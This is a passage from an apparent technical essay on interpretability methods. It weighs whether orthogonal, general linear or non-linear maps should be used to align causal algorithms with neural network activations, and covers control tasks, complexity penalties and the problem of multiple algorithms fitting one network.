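| B, B | 0 | 1.1 |

Suppose the base is "A, A" and the intervention replaces its second symbol with the one from a source. If the source is "A, B", source minus base is (−0.1, 0.1), and the intervention should copy all of it. If the source is "B, A", the second symbols already agree, so the intervention should copy nothing, but the difference is (−1, 1), ten times the first one. A matrix that copies (−0.1, 0.1) in full also copies (−1, 1) in full, so neither an orthogonal nor a general linear map can perform the swap exactly for both sources. Reading the second symbol is like reading the second digit of a decimal number,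 which requires identifying the first digit and subtracting it, a non-linear operation.

In this case a low IIA from both kinds of matrix would be misleading, and switching from one to the other wouldn't help. It is less clear how often this happens in large models. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no known example of a pretrained large language model that realises a causal variable non-linearly.

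Linear maps can handle some curved representations, although these are sometimes cited as counterexamples. Sutter and colleagues mention the days of the week, which some language models place on a circle, and numbers, which some place on a helix. A circle lies in a plane, and swapping both coordinates of the plane moves the base from one day to another without leaving the circle. A matrix with $k = 2$ can therefore swap the day, and it can be orthogonal if that plane is perpendicular to the encodings of everything else that matters. Geiger and colleagues accordingly count such circles as multi-dimensional *linear* features. The curve matters more for interventions that move part of the way between two days, because the straight line between them leaves the circle.

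Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss a variable, but if they allow every invertible function, they will find whatever they look for. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. The possible solutions all place some further limit on the map, and some of these limits are also relevant to the choice between orthogonal and linear maps.

### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

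The theorem's lookup table covers only a fixed set of inputs, and the experiment with new names shows that this limitation matters in practice. Testing on unfamiliar inputs should be standard for every class of map, because it takes little effort and reveals maps that have memorised their training data.

Generalisation to new examples is a weak guide to the choice between orthogonal and linear maps. A parasite feature joins two directions that the network really has, so we have no reason to expect it to fail on new examples. The linear map that made food and entertainment control the sentiment of a review had a strong effect even with new vocabulary. Generalisation also can't justify preferring the simpler class of maps. On the trained Pythia model with new names, the reversible map scored higher than the orthogonal one, so a researcher who used this test alone would choose the most flexible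 map.

New inputs are more useful if they differ from the training data in a way that could make a misleading map fail. For example, if a map seems to let gender control the verb, one could add sentences with plural subjects. A map that just pushes activations towards "plural" would start from different activations in these sentences and might no longer produce the effects it was trained for.

### Penalising complexity

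The same debate arose earlier over probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute a variable that the network doesn't represent in any usable form. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) proposed reporting accuracy against the probe's complexity instead of a single score, and Voita and Titov (2020) proposed probes based on minimum description length, which also measures how much information it takes to describe the solution. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers never settled the debate.

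For alignment maps, the Pythia experiment gives a rough curve of this kind. Aligning the algorithm with the network takes a deep reversible map before training but only a one-layer map after it. This change in required complexity is more informative about the network than the eight-layer map's perfect score, which hardly changes with training.

The largest stretch that an intervention allows, which is never above 1 for an orthogonal map, distinguishes orthogonal from linear maps better than the number of free parameters does. A researcher could penalise the stretch during training and plot IIA against it. If a stretch of 1.2 were enough for a high IIA, slightly slanted encodings would be a natural explanation, but if the map needed a stretch of 50, a parasite or an amplified trace would be more likely.

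Like angles, the stretch depends on how the weights are written, so the penalty would make most sense in a residual stream with RMSNorm.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) dealt with powerful probes by also training them on a control task, which a probe can solve only by memorising. A probe that does well on both tasks reveals little about the network. *CausalGym* applied control tasks to alignment maps.

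Of these limits, control tasks help most in choosing between orthogonal and linear maps, because one can run the same control with both and compare how far the real variable's score exceeds the control's. A wider class of maps is worth using only if it raises the real score by more than the control score. With linear maps, the real carry in addition scores barely higher than the invented rules.

An untrained network is another control. It has learned no algorithm, so a high IIA must come from the map or from the structure of a random network. On the indirect object task, the reversible maps failed this control by reaching a high IIA when the same names appeared in training and testing, while the orthogonal map scored much lower. Nobody ran the control with an invertible matrix, which would show directly how invertible linear maps compare with the other two kinds.

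The results of these controls depend on the details of the task, however. With new names, the reversible maps failed on the untrained network, as they should, and so passed that control. But in the test with a known answer, the same kind of map aligned a trained network with the wrong algorithm. A useful set of controls should therefore include both an untrained network and a trained one whose algorithm is known.

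### Asking what implementation is for

The theorem revives an old problem in philosophy. Early accounts held that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping from its states to the computation's states preserves the transitions between them. Critics replied that such mappings are too easy to find, so almost any system would implement almost any computation. Causal abstraction also requires the mapping to hold under interventions. The theorem shows that this requirement doesn't solve the problem if we can choose the mapping freely.

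In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues argue that the translations we permit should depend on what we want from computational explanations, and that such questions are best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction.

They also require that an internal representation carry information about something, that the system use this information, and that the representation be capable of being wrong. They allow a sense in which even the circuit that stores only $V_1$ and the answer represents the first equality, because the right operation on it changes the output as expected. Without this allowance, the requirement of use would seem to exclude a trace that nothing reads. With it, the requirement is fairly permissive, since the theorem's lookup table also changes the output as expected.

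This account doesn't settle the choice between orthogonal and linear maps either. Geiger and colleagues write that rotating the activations of the equality network is enough, then restate this as applying invertible linear functions. The difference doesn't matter for that network, because the orthogonal map already succeeds. Where the two classes of map give different results, Geiger and colleagues' emphasis on prediction suggests testing which map better predicts the effects of interventions it wasn't trained on, such as swapping the whole plane that a map uses.

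Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the type of map case by case, and using a matrix if there is reason to think that the network encodes the variable linearly. That reason would have to come from evidence other than the search itself, since a high IIA with a matrix is the result in question.

### Several algorithms for one network

Even restricting the class of maps may not narrow the candidates to one algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) found that several algorithms can fit the same network, and that one algorithm can fit different subspaces of it.

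The equality network fits both the model with $V_1$ alone and the model with $V_1$ and $V_2$, which is harmless because the second model describes the same computation in more detail. And-Or and And-Or-And are a more serious case because they describe different intermediate computations. With the reversible maps, the network fits both, even when it was trained to use only one of them.

Narrower classes of map usually leave fewer candidate algorithms. In the counting networks, linear maps fitted both the one-count and two-count programs, while orthogonal maps fitted mostly the one-count program. This isn't enough reason to prefer orthogonal maps, because a shorter list of algorithms isn't necessarily more accurate. Swapping individual neurons is more restrictive still, and in the equality network it ruled out an algorithm that an orthogonal map fitted perfectly. The networks trained on And-Or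 and And-Or-And can be used to check both whether a class of maps keeps the right algorithm and whether it rules out the wrong one.
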